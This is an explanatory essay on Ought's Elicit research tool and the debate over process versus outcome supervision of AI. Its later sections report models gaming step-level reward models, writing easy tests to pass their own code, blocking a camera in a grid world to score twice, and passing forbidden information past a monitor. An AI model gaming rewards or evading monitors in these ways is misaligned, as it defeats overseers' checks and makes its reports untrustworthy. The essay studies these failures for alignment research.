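In the last quarter of 2021, Ought used the one-sentence answers as a case study in making a single task reliable. It first gave GPT-3 a few examples in the prompt. The answers were often irrelevant or hard to understand, and some were hallucinations, meaning the abstract did not support them.

Ought then became one of the first organizations to fine-tune GPT-3. This made the answers clearer and more relevant, but at first it also made hallucination worse. Ought did not explain why. The people who wrote the training examples may have sometimes added things they knew from elsewhere, and the model may have learned to do the same. That would fit with the later results, since hallucination fell when Ought fine-tuned the model on a series of better datasets, and the answers did not become less relevant.

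OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) gives a simpler account, in which Elicit's fine-tuned model produced answers that were 24% easier to understand, 17% more accurate and 33% better overall than those from prompting. These figures don't necessarily contradict Ought's account, since OpenAI may have been describing a later version of the model. But OpenAI was announcing fine-tuning as a product, and it did not say who judged the answers or how many they judged.

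By April 2022, Ought had still not solved the problem. Replying to a reader under Ought's post, Stuhlmüller said that fine-tuning had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which he called "obviously still unacceptable". If each answer has a 10% chance of misrepresenting its abstract and the errors are independent, a table of eight papers has a 57% chance of containing at least one misrepresentation. Ought's user guide described Elicit's output in general as around 80% to 90% accurate.

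Ought called this a case of a model that was "capable but unaligned". GPT-3 received the whole abstract, which contained all the information it needed, and could have avoided hallucination by copying out the most relevant sentence word for word. Ought concluded that GPT-3 was able to give a supported answer but was not reliably doing what the user wanted. GPT-3 had been trained to continue internet text plausibly, and a particular abstract does not always support a plausible statement about creatine.

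Because Ought blamed the errors on GPT-3's training rather than its ability, it worked on better examples instead of waiting for a larger model. But some of the errors may have come from a lack of ability. Being able to copy a sentence does not prove that a model can write a new one accurately, and Ought wanted new sentences because they were often more relevant than anything in the abstract.

Several of the remedies Stuhlmüller suggested came from the human experiments. They included training a second model to check the first, having models debate an answer, splitting the checking into smaller steps, and letting models trained on different data vote. In April 2022 these were ideas for the future, and the version of Elicit people were using relied mostly on imitating good examples.

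### Who used it

Ought reported in April 2022 that over 1,500 people used Elicit each month, more than 150 of them on more than five days a month. About each month's users, it reported that 60% had also used Elicit in an earlier month. In a February survey, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit went away, while technology companies typically aim for 40%. By August, about 10,000 people were using it each month.

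At least 8% of users had ties to effective altruism or the related rationalist community, so Elicit had spread well beyond the circles that funded Ought. One reader within those circles, who worked on AI alignment, had given up using Elicit for that subject after a few searches found nothing, apparently because much of the research appears on online forums that Elicit did not cover.

Maggie Appleton, a designer, got access to an early version of Elicit in July 2021 and joined Ought a year later. In *Joining Ought* (2022), she wrote that Elicit found papers about as well as Google Scholar. She liked that each paper came with a short answer to her question, so she could see why Elicit had returned it and decide whether to read it. She added that people still needed to check the answers.

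These figures show that people found Elicit useful, but they are weak evidence of whether it improved anyone's reasoning. Survey respondents are often a product's keenest users. Elicit was also free, and Ought agreed that willingness to pay would be one of the best signs of its value. Respondents rated Elicit most useful for finding papers (7.8 out of 10) and defining research questions (7.1). They found it less helpful for understanding a paper's contents, which is closer to the thinking Ought had tried to divide among people. Ought considered running a randomized trial of Elicit but had not yet done so.

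### How much was left of the human experiments?

In March 2022, Ought described factored cognition as the basis of Elicit's architecture. Elicit fit that description but left out much of what had made the human experiments difficult.

The biggest difference was that Mosaic participants had to invent their own subquestions, while Elicit's staff chose the steps in advance and used the same ones for every question. They could do this because scientists already have a detailed procedure for reviewing literature, called a systematic review. Byun told Latent Space in 2024 that the approach was to work out the steps an expert takes and train a model to do each one. Users could add a column, in effect asking the same subquestion about eight papers, but they did not have to decide how to divide the problem.

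Each step also had more context than a Mosaic participant with a 400-character limit. Elicit's models read a whole abstract, usually several times that length, and the models that ranked papers and wrote answers also saw the researcher's original question. But an abstract leaves out most of a paper, so Elicit could have the same problem that Ought's judges had with short extracts from film reviews.

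Elicit had less checking built in than the experiments on film reviews, which had used several judges for each step and an opposing expert. Nobody routinely checked Elicit's answers before users saw them. The closest thing to an opposing expert was the feature that looked for criticism, but it found objections to the paper, not to Elicit's summary. Ought learned about mistakes from users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, contractors who evaluated samples, and its own use of Elicit in research.

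Users therefore had to do most of the checking themselves, and Ought advised them to open each row and compare it with the abstract or the full paper. Ought also renamed the column from "Answer to your question" to "Takeaway from abstract", partly because users could not tell where the answers came from. Checking one answer was easy enough, but nobody was going to read the other 992 abstracts to find out whether the ranking had missed something important.

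Nothing in the workflow was recursive. Unlike a participant in Mosaic, a model in Elicit could not split a hard question into further questions. It could only return an answer or an indication that it had none. The researcher, not Elicit, combined the eight takeaways into an overall answer. Ought did give an example in August 2022 that broke down the question of whether a study was double-blind over several levels, but as an illustration of where Elicit was going.

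Elicit therefore did not answer the questions that the human experiments had left open. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that Ought would have run the same experiments on models in 2017 if good enough ones had existed. By 2022 Ought had models that could do some of the work, but it described them as "barely capable enough" to replace crowd workers, which limited how much it could learn from them.

### Plans for splitting questions automatically

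Ought planned to have Elicit choose its own decompositions. Ought's April 2022 roadmap contains two examples, but Elicit could not yet carry out either.

In one example, a researcher asks of a paper, "What was the effect?", which is hard to answer if the study tested several treatments on several groups of people. Elicit would first identify the groups, then the treatments each group received, and then the outcomes measured for each pair of group and treatment. For each combination, it would look up the size of the effect and whether it was statistically significant. A study with two groups, three treatments and four outcomes could have 24 effects, so Elicit would summarize them or show only the relevant ones. The answer to one subquestion determines which subquestions come next, as often happened in Mosaic.

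In the other example, Elicit would plan a whole literature review. Asked how caffeine affects longevity, it would propose a procedure:

- Search for the 1,000 papers most likely to contain relevant information, even indirectly.
- Keep only studies published after 2015.
- Read the titles and abstracts to find the most relevant randomized trials.
- Keep only trials with at least 100 participants.
- Keep only studies of humans.

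The researcher could change the procedure, for instance by lowering the minimum number of participants, and could later inspect any step. This would make it easier to notice a bad plan, such as one that relies on randomized trials when hardly anyone has run a trial long enough to measure lifespan, but it might not reveal a mistake in carrying out the plan. If a model misread 1,200 participants as 12, the procedure would exclude the study, and the researcher would find the error only by looking through the rejected papers. Ought recognized that small errors could build up over many steps, and planned to add checks that people could understand.

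Elicit kept its fixed workflows for several more years before moving to agents that write and run a procedure for each task, as Stuhlmüller explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*.

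## Should AI be supervised on its process or its outcomes?

In 2019 Ought had been ready to use systems trained end-to-end, as long as people could judge their answers. By April 2022 it had turned against them. In a post that month, Stuhlmüller and Byun set out Ought's case for process supervision (choosing steps for their soundness) over outcome supervision (choosing them for their results). They said that almost none of the ideas were new, and gave most of the credit for any that were to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. Their argument ran as follows:

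- Process-based systems can help with tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from.
- Systems trained on results will eventually game the measure of those results.
- Both kinds of system are hard to abandon once people have built around them, outcome-based ones especially.
- Nobody yet knows which kind the most powerful systems will be.
- Researchers should therefore push for process-based training now.

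### Three ways to build a question-answerer

Most systems fall between the two extremes. Suppose developers want a system that answers questions by searching the web. In the outcome-based version, they train one neural network to turn questions into answers, adjusting the searching and the writing together to improve the answers. In the process-based version, they train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and shorten long answers. Each network learns from people who demonstrate its task or judge its performance.

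Some systems fall between process and outcome supervision. They keep the separate parts but learn whichever queries lead to highly rated final answers. Ought's example was WebGPT, an OpenAI model that browses the web. Training on ratings can change the purpose of a query. A person who wants to know whether creatine improves memory might search for randomized trials. But if users who already take creatine give higher ratings to a yes, a system trained on ratings might learn to search for pages that support a yes. Anyone could still read its queries, but they would no longer be an honest attempt to find out whether creatine improves memory.

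Stuhlmüller and Byun made the same point about MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess. One of its three parts predicts what follows each move, as a model of the game would. But its developers trained all three parts together to win, so that part need not represent the game in a way a person would recognize.

### Results that come too late

People often trust a conclusion without having seen similar ones turn out right. Archaeologists estimate the age of the oldest stone tools from the layer of sediment around them. They estimate the layer's age from minerals that recorded the direction of the earth's magnetic field. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it.

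Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI to earn trust in the same way on questions such as the long-term effects of vaccines or the merits of a government policy. Otherwise, they feared, AI would improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. It might become very good at predicting what will happen in 30 minutes but remain poor at predicting 30 years ahead.

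This part of the argument depends on factored cognition working. It also assumes that people know which steps are sound, which they often learned from results. Engineers test a telescope's parts before launch, and medical researchers trust randomized trials partly because other kinds of study have misled them. Process supervision therefore still depends on outcomes, because it applies lessons from questions people have been able to check to questions they can't. This is more promising for reviewing drug trials than for AI policy, where people have seen few results.

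### Gaming the measure

The safety argument starts from the fact that developers cannot write down everything they care about. They instead train a system on a stand-in, such as user ratings, that does not fully separate what is good from what only seems good. A weak system can raise its ratings only by doing better work, but a much stronger one may find it easier to deceive the raters, tamper with sensors or corrupt an institution. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought this would eventually happen and could be catastrophic.

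*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a milder example. An assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction could steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action on its own, a later change in their preferences would not raise that action's rating, so training would not encourage the assistant to steer them.

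Ought called process supervision "safety by construction", but its argument was more cautious than that. It said that people may be able to avoid gaming if they understand what every component does and why it should do that job well. It also acknowledged that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts its internal connections to improve the performance of the whole network. Using smaller networks with readable text between them reduces the room for hidden reasoning but doesn't eliminate it.

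Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried that process-based systems would not last. A team can start with meaningful steps and then adjust every step to raise one overall score. The score nearly always improves, but the steps gradually lose their meaning. Image recognition and language processing had already moved from structured systems to end-to-end training. Stuhlmüller and Byun imagined that an advanced process-based system might prevent this by having one component reject any change that made another component's role less clear. A reader asked why the people running the system would include such a rule when they were under pressure to raise the score. The reader was more hopeful about reuse. A company building a robot arm could save money by combining a general vision network with a general movement network, and the two would need a common description of objects.

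### What counts as process supervision?

People use the term "process supervision" for at least three different practices. *Iterated Decomposition*, a January 2023 Ought paper by Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, includes a taxonomy that helps to separate them. It distinguishes practices by who designs the steps, what the steps do, what they are for, and whether they actually cause the answer. It also covers who supervises, for what purpose, and whether the supervisor knows the right answer.

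| Practice | Who designs the steps | What the supervision is for |
|---|---|---|
| Building a system from separately trained parts | Developers | Teaching each part its own job |
| Rewarding individual steps | Usually the model, as it writes out its reasoning | Training the model, or choosing among its solutions |
| Checking steps during development | Developers | Finding and repairing the part that failed |

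In 2022, Elicit was an example of a system built from separate parts. Reppert and colleagues said that the checking in their own work was done by developers, who "always have access to the correct answer". For instance, when Elicit misdescribed the placebo in a trial, a developer compared its description with the gold standard, then looked back through the steps to see whether Elicit had chosen the wrong passage or misread the right one.

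This is a sensible way to fix software, but it differs from the 2022 argument. Nobody has a gold standard for a policy's effects 30 years from now. A developer who keeps the changes that raise accuracy is also partly supervising outcomes, even if people designed every step. Ought said that it balanced steps that improved performance against steps that reflected ideal reasoning.

Rewards for individual steps can also depend on outcomes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common way to score steps without paying people to judge each one. A model continues from the same step many times, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 15 of 20 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. The score measures whether the step is useful for getting the answer, which is not quite the same as whether it is sound.

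### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues ran the first experiment that directly compared the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version of the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. They gave another version only five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it on those that reached the right final answer.

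They also trained a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's work, to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. The table shows the two versions' results with answers chosen by majority vote and by the reward model. For the last column, people checked solutions with correct final answers for mistakes in the reasoning.

| Training and choice of answer | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
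|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training produced almost equally good answers, but outcome supervision led to more bad reasoning behind those answers. One problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on final answers correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and reached the right answer, 12.

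The figures for reasoning are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if one were enough. The reward model also complicates the comparison because, although it was trained only on final answers, its scores matched people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected it was easier for the model to recognize a good step than to work out the answer itself. When they used a reward model of this kind to train the version that had seen only five worked examples, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

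Outcome supervision therefore indirectly provided much of the benefit of process supervision. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to math, where a bad step seldom leads to the right answer. In other domains, bad behavior may improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

### Choosing a solution or learning to write one

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) got a clearer result on harder problems. They paid people to mark each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and used the resulting 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to train a reward model based on GPT-4. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. For example, a solution with ten steps, each rated 95% likely to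 be correct, would score about 60%.

The reward model then picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and was right 78.2% of the time. It clearly beat a reward model trained on final answers, even though that model had trained on about ten times as many solutions. On recent science and math exams, it chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, and those trained on step labels still did better, though in that test a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

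Known answers helped even here, because the researchers could use them to find solutions that looked convincing but ended in the wrong answer. They mostly showed labelers these solutions, which exposed mistakes in the current reward model. From experiments with smaller models, they estimated that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented the work as good for alignment as well as performance, since process supervision "directly trains the model" to reason in ways people endorse. The experiment did not test that claim, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions to earn higher rewards. They showed that a judge trained on steps is better at choosing among finished solutions. A model trained to score well with that judge might behave quite differently.

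### Sound-looking steps

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested such training on a small language model, using problems from AIME, an American math competition. The model was rewarded only with scores from publicly available reward models that judge steps. It learned to earn more than 0.9 out of 1 while getting fewer than 4% of the problems right. The researchers attributed 43% of the gain in reward to style. One reward model encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning, while another encouraged very short text that avoided errors by saying almost nothing. The second reward model's scores also tended to stay high when the researchers attached a solution to an unrelated question.

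Other researchers have seen similar behavior. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that models rewarded for accurate sentences learned to write ones that were correct but added nothing. In *ScalePRM* (2025), part of the reward depended on the share of steps that were correct, so models broke simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with one mistake in five steps is 80% correct, but adding 15 trivial steps raises that to 95%.

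So models can game step-by-step supervision too, at least when a model does the judging. People may be harder to fool, although Ought's judges also accepted arguments with missing steps, and having people read every step of millions of attempts is impractical. Better rewards do help, since one design in *ScalePRM* that combined judgments of the steps with a judgment of the whole solution produced a stronger math model than training on checked answers did.

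### DeepSeek's choice

Early in its work on reasoning, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried rewarding steps and gave up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct, and concluded that using a model as the judge would inevitably invite gaming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company instead used a simple program to compare final math answers with known ones and to run code on prepared tests. It used no neural reward model to judge either steps or outcomes on these tasks.

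For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. The training method subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose four solutions are right and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve are wrong and get 0. Each right solution is then weighted about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes everything in the right solutions more likely, including any bad steps that happened to lead to a right answer.

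DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back, so it gave an experimental version, R1-Zero, no human examples of reasoning at this stage. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, and its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human competitor. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek added some readable examples and a reward for sticking to one language. It found that the reward slightly lowered performance and accepted the loss, but the tradeoff is a small example of the pressure that Stuhlmüller and Byun had described.

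The result also bears on a commenter's objection to their post. The commenter thought that a system trained for a particular outcome is easier to predict than one with thousands of lines of human-written rules, and that it is easier to search automatically for inputs that make it fail. The commenter concluded that people should spend their limited time specifying outcomes better instead of designing and correcting complicated processes.

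For math, this seems right. A final answer takes a few characters, while a worked solution takes a paragraph, and R1-Zero learned a great deal from the answers alone. But DeepSeek acknowledged that it had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, and for those it relied on human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Nobody can specify an outcome for a 30-year policy in a form that will give feedback this year.

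The claim about prediction also has a limit, because people can know what a system will try to achieve without knowing how. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. They could have predicted that AlphaGo would try to win, but not how. That was harmless because people only wanted it to win. If the outcome measure is flawed, people need to know how the system will pursue it.

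### Judging a step before its results are in

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used that move to illustrate what their training method would give up. They work at Google DeepMind, and their senior author is Rohin Shah, who had commented on Ought's experiments. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize all the rewards that follow:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", counts only the current reward and an overseer's estimate, *a*, of how useful the action will be later:

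r₁ + a₁

The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. Ought's post had proposed much the same for a business adviser, which would imitate decisions that look good in advance rather than those that later prove profitable.

In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct test cases and another for code that passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy test cases and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own test cases but did better on a separate set the researchers had kept back. Both versions received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward for passing code could also reinforce the earlier test-writing step.

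This is an important qualification to the case for rewarding steps. Ordinary training also reinforces a step for the later rewards it helps to earn, whatever the judge of that step intended. The same effect appeared over a longer series of actions in a simulated grid world, where a program was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. When its training took enough future rewards into account, the program learned to block the camera with a box so it could score twice. When trained with MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

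Approval of a step must not depend on what happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of a model finish the task and used the result as the approval, reward gaming returned. This result counts against automatic step labels of the kind *MM-PRM* describes, at least as a safety measure.

MONA does not prevent gaming that takes only one action, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. The overseer can also be misled about whether a step is good. The experiments with language models had only two steps, and in the programming test the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. A system trained with MONA would also be unlikely to discover a strategy as surprising as AlphaGo's. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems because the risks from those systems were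 still limited.

### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

All of these methods judge text, and a model's text may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Reppert and colleagues noted that when a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, the answer may not depend on that reasoning. If a second model has only that reasoning to solve the task with, its answer must depend on it.

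*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this dependence in 16 leading models. The researchers removed one written step at a time to see whether the answer changed, and showed a model one step alone to see whether that was enough to produce the answer. In most of the models, the steps made so little difference that the researchers called them decorative. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception. Removing a step changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 54% on grade-school math.

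The exceptions were models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. If they learned mostly from checked answers, as DeepSeek-R1 did, outcome supervision can make written steps matter more, which one would not expect from Ought's argument. However, the test is imperfect because a model may redo the missing step on an easy problem, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the step was useless.

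A step can also mislead its reader even when it affects the answer. In a simulated loan-review task, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training led a model to pass on information it was supposed to leave out, without a monitor noticing. Seeing every step is therefore not enough if the steps were trained together. This result is the strongest later evidence for Ought's insistence on training parts separately.

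### Which predictions held?

In January 2023, Reppert and colleagues predicted that without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". That prediction has held up well wherever a program can check the answer. Two years later, DeepSeek got its results by abandoning rewards for steps. That is only one company's experience, but *Stop Summation* (2025) also reported few successful uses of step rewards in training models to reason. The question remains open, since the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents rewards for steps, for outcomes and for mixtures of the two as options with different weaknesses.

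Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that impressive results from process supervision would change researchers' tastes. Lightman and colleagues produced such a result within 14 months. It inspired a lot of work on reward models that score individual steps, but DeepSeek still went back to rewarding final answers.

Ought was right that systems would game outcome measures, although the clearest cases here come from simple experiments. It did not foresee how easily a model could game a judge of its steps. Its phrase "safety by construction" could describe a system whose parts learn separately from people who understand each job, but not a model trained to earn high scores for its steps from another model.

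The evidence confirms only half of the claim about slow results. DeepSeek's difficulty with tasks that lack a reliable reward shows a real limit of outcome supervision, but none of these experiments shows that process supervision can overcome it. All the measured successes come from tasks with known answers, because researchers need those answers to measure success.

Stuhlmüller and Byun made a prediction that remains untested. They expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would switch to process supervision for the most important uses, provided that someone had already worked out how. Farquhar and colleagues gave much the same reason for developing MONA before anyone needed it.

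## Did splitting tasks into visible steps make Elicit more accurate?

In January 2023, Reppert and colleagues reported tests on three kinds of question about scientific papers. On each, an experimental program beat the method Elicit was then using. For example, accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65%. But most of the improvement came from making better use of long papers, and the steps that most resembled human reasoning contributed almost nothing.

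### Programs made of small questions

The tests grew out of two tools that Ought had released for free a few months earlier. One was the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial that Ought dates to September 2022. It teaches programmers to write "recipes", Ought's name for programs that combine many calls to a language model. Each call is a single request and its reply.

Ought's tutorial turned many ideas from its human experiments into short programs that anyone could run. One chapter, *Finding relevant paragraphs*, gives a simple way to find out whom a study looked at. The program sends each paragraph of the paper to the model separately and in parallel, and the model returns the probability that the paragraph answers the question. The program keeps the paragraphs with the highest probabilities, and a later step answers the question using only those. In other chapters, models debate each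 other, check the steps of an argument, or split a question into subquestions that they can split again.

The other tool was ICE, short for Interactive Composition Explorer, which records every call in such a program. One answer can take hundreds of calls, so a developer who sees only a wrong answer can't easily tell where the mistake happened. ICE shows the calls as a tree in a web browser. The developer can list all calls of one kind, such as the question about each paragraph, and open any of them to see the exact text the model received and wrote back. Ought (2022) reported using ICE in its own work on Elicit.

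People could also carry out some or all of the steps instead of models. Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* turns the idea behind Mosaic into a rule for programmers. A recipe is good if the overall answer would be good when a person did each step well without seeing the others. This definition doesn't mention models or test scores.

### Five steps for improving a program

Reppert and colleagues called their way of working iterated decomposition. A developer goes through five steps:

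1. Write a very simple program, such as one that finds the most relevant paragraph and then answers from it.
2. Run it on papers for which people have already prepared gold-standard answers.
3. Score the program's answers against the gold standard.
4. Look through the recorded calls in ICE to find the step that went wrong.
5. Improve that step, for instance by splitting it further, giving the model more context or asking it to reason before it answers.

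The developer then repeats steps 2 to 5 until the program works well or the time or money runs out.

To prepare the gold standards for the medical questions, two contractors separately answered each question, and an Ought worker turned their answers into a final one, usually after substantial changes. Ought's staff also corrected errors they noticed while scoring. These corrections were sensible but may have raised the scores a little, because a wrong gold-standard answer is easier to notice when the program's answer differs from it than when the program makes the same mistake.

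### Was there a placebo?

Elicit's existing method, select-then-generate, first used a small model to rank a paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question. A version of GPT-3 then read only the top paragraph and generated either an answer or a statement that the paragraph did not mention one. This was cheap to run, but if the small model ranked the wrong paragraph first, GPT-3 could not correct the error.

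The researchers tested it by asking whether randomized trials used a placebo and what the placebo was. They chose this task partly because it was fairly easy and they wanted to start where decomposition was likely to succeed. Select-then-generate was right about whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 trials. In all 14 mistakes, it missed a placebo that had been used. The chosen paragraph contained no sign of a placebo in ten of these cases, and mentioned one without fully describing it in the other four. In a trial of vitamin C for severely ill patients, for example, the ranking picked a paragraph comparing deaths in the vitamin C and placebo groups instead of one explaining that the placebo was the same sugar solution without the vitamin.

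The new program approached the question in two ways. First, it identified the trial's arms (groups given different treatments), described each one, and asked whether any looked like a placebo group. If one did, it asked whether participants could tell which group they were in. These steps followed the researchers' own reasoning when they read a trial. Second, the program asked whether each paragraph indicated a placebo. The answer from this part was no if any paragraph indicated that there was no placebo; otherwise, one yes was enough to make it yes. The program then combined the two results.

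Reppert and colleagues also tested two much simpler methods. One put as much of the paper as would fit into a single prompt. The other was a keyword rule that used no language model. It returned "no" if the paper contained a term like "open-label", which means that everyone knows who is getting which treatment. Otherwise, it returned "yes" if the paper contained the word "placebo", and copied the first sentence containing that word as its description.

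| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 trials) | What was it? (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Select-then-generate | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |
| New program | 98% | 65% |

The recorded calls showed that the improvement on the yes-or-no question came almost entirely from asking about each paragraph. The steps about trial arms did not help. Whenever these steps found a possible placebo group, the model also concluded that participants might know which group they were in, so this part of the program returned "unclear". In one antibiotic trial, the program correctly described the placebo as the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle, but the model answered that participants could tell the difference.

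In the earlier orange urine example, readers missed a problem with the placebo because no one saw both relevant facts. Here the model's input contained the relevant facts, but its conclusion was wrong. The researchers' question was reasonable, but the model was not good enough to answer it correctly.

The final score hid this fault. The program was right about 47 of the 48 trials, so anyone who saw only that figure might have credited the careful reasoning about trial arms. Removing those steps and rerunning the program would also have shown that they were useless, but the records in ICE showed why they were useless.

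The keyword rule got 45 trials right, only two fewer than a program that queried a language model about every paragraph. Most papers on trials with a placebo say plainly that one was used, so a method that searches the whole text will usually find the statement. The yes-or-no result is therefore good evidence that a method should read more than one paragraph, but weak evidence that the task needed elaborate decomposition.

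Describing the placebo was a better test because the first sentence containing the word "placebo" seldom explains what the placebo was. The keyword rule succeeded in only two of 20 trials. The new program had the model compare paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant ones, then answered from several of them. It succeeded in 13 trials, compared with five for select-then-generate. The difference is large, but if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this big about once in 40 tests.

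### Did participants follow the treatment?

In the second set of tests, a program had to name the experiments in a paper, list the arms of each, and report adherence, meaning how well participants in each arm followed the planned treatment. Adherence matters because a drug may seem to have a small effect when many people stopped taking it. Keywords don't help much in finding it, because papers describe adherence in many different ways.

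Select-then-generate was right about adherence in 53% of 135 arms. A program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, because the papers gave adherence information for only 56 of the arms. Select-then-generate wrongly replied "not mentioned" for 51 of those 56, each time because the paragraph it selected did not contain the information. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, the same method of writing answers reached 77%.

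They therefore worked on finding paragraphs. Fine-tuning a model for this worked well, but it required training data and made the step harder to interpret, so they looked for another way. They asked how likely GPT-3 would be to say that a paragraph did not mention the answer. If the reply has *t* tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-3 gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the paragraph's score is

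(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

A low score means that GPT-3 assigns a low probability to "not mentioned" given the paragraph, which suggests the paragraph contains the answer. The program kept every paragraph that scored below a threshold, instead of only the best one. The share of relevant paragraphs it found rose from 9% to 76%, and accuracy on adherence rose to 61%.

Several other changes seemed just as sensible. In "pruning", the model reviewed the selected paragraphs together and discarded any that were unnecessary. In another version, it added missing context to each paragraph in square brackets, such as the name of the person "she" refers to. The researchers also gave the model worked examples, each with a question, excerpts from a paper and an expert's answer.

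| Version | Experiments (50) | Arms (50) | Adherence (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select-then-generate | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Better selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| Better selection, pruning | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| Better selection, added context | 65% | 75% | 54% |
| Better selection, examples for selecting | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| Better selection, examples for selecting, pruning | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| Better selection, examples for answering | 70% | 86% | 70% |

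Pruning made it slightly easier to identify experiments but lowered accuracy on arms and adherence. It tended to throw out useful paragraphs along with useless ones. The bracketed notes were meant to fix a problem Ought's human judges had also faced, when a short extract from a film review made little sense by itself. The notes helped with naming experiments but added confusion about adherence, where the statements were mostly clear already.

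Worked examples for the answering step helped most. For a trial of nutritional supplements, the earlier version reported only that compliance was good. The version with examples added that patients took in about 400 kilocalories a day, a detail also in the gold standard. The examples had shown the model how much detail to include. The version with examples also wrongly replied "not mentioned" for only 18 arms. But in 12 cases it reported adherence where the gold standard had none, up from six with select-then-generate.

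### The same two steps

The researchers then tried their methods on QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers, written by specialists in that field. On a sample of 100 questions that didn't depend on tables or figures, select-then-generate was right 38% of the time. Better selection raised this to 55%, and worked examples raised it to 69%. Pruning again lowered accuracy slightly.

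Here the developers reused the methods from the medical trials and only replaced the worked examples with ones from QASPER, so they were not tuning a program to the papers they tested it on. The versions also ranked in the same order as they had on adherence, which makes it less likely that the top one did best by chance.

But the winning program still had the same two steps as select-then-generate, finding the relevant text and then answering from it. It did better because it used a stronger model to choose the paragraphs, passed more of them to the answering step, and included examples of good answers. Visible steps helped the developers see which part needed work. The results do not show that more steps would have helped, and accuracy often fell when the researchers added them.

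### Who decides what a good step is?

In April 2022, Ought wrote that people who don't use outcomes must mainly judge whether a step is "structurally the right thing to do". Nine months later, Reppert and colleagues were deciding which steps to change by comparing the program's final answers with the correct ones, which they always had. They were using outcomes to design a process that was supposed to be an alternative to relying on outcomes.

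There are good reasons to work this way. Developers used the gold standard to detect that a program had failed, but they found the cause by reading the steps and fixed it with changes they could explain. They tried a handful of versions of the participant-flow program, whereas end-to-end training can make millions of tiny adjustments that nobody reads. A step is much less likely to lose its meaning when the changes are few and deliberate. The finished program also works on papers for which nobody has prepared answers.

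Ought's April post argued that things would probably go well if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the world, even with "small amounts of outcome-based optimization". The developers moved away from the fine-tuned model partly because it was harder to interpret, so they did not choose by score alone.

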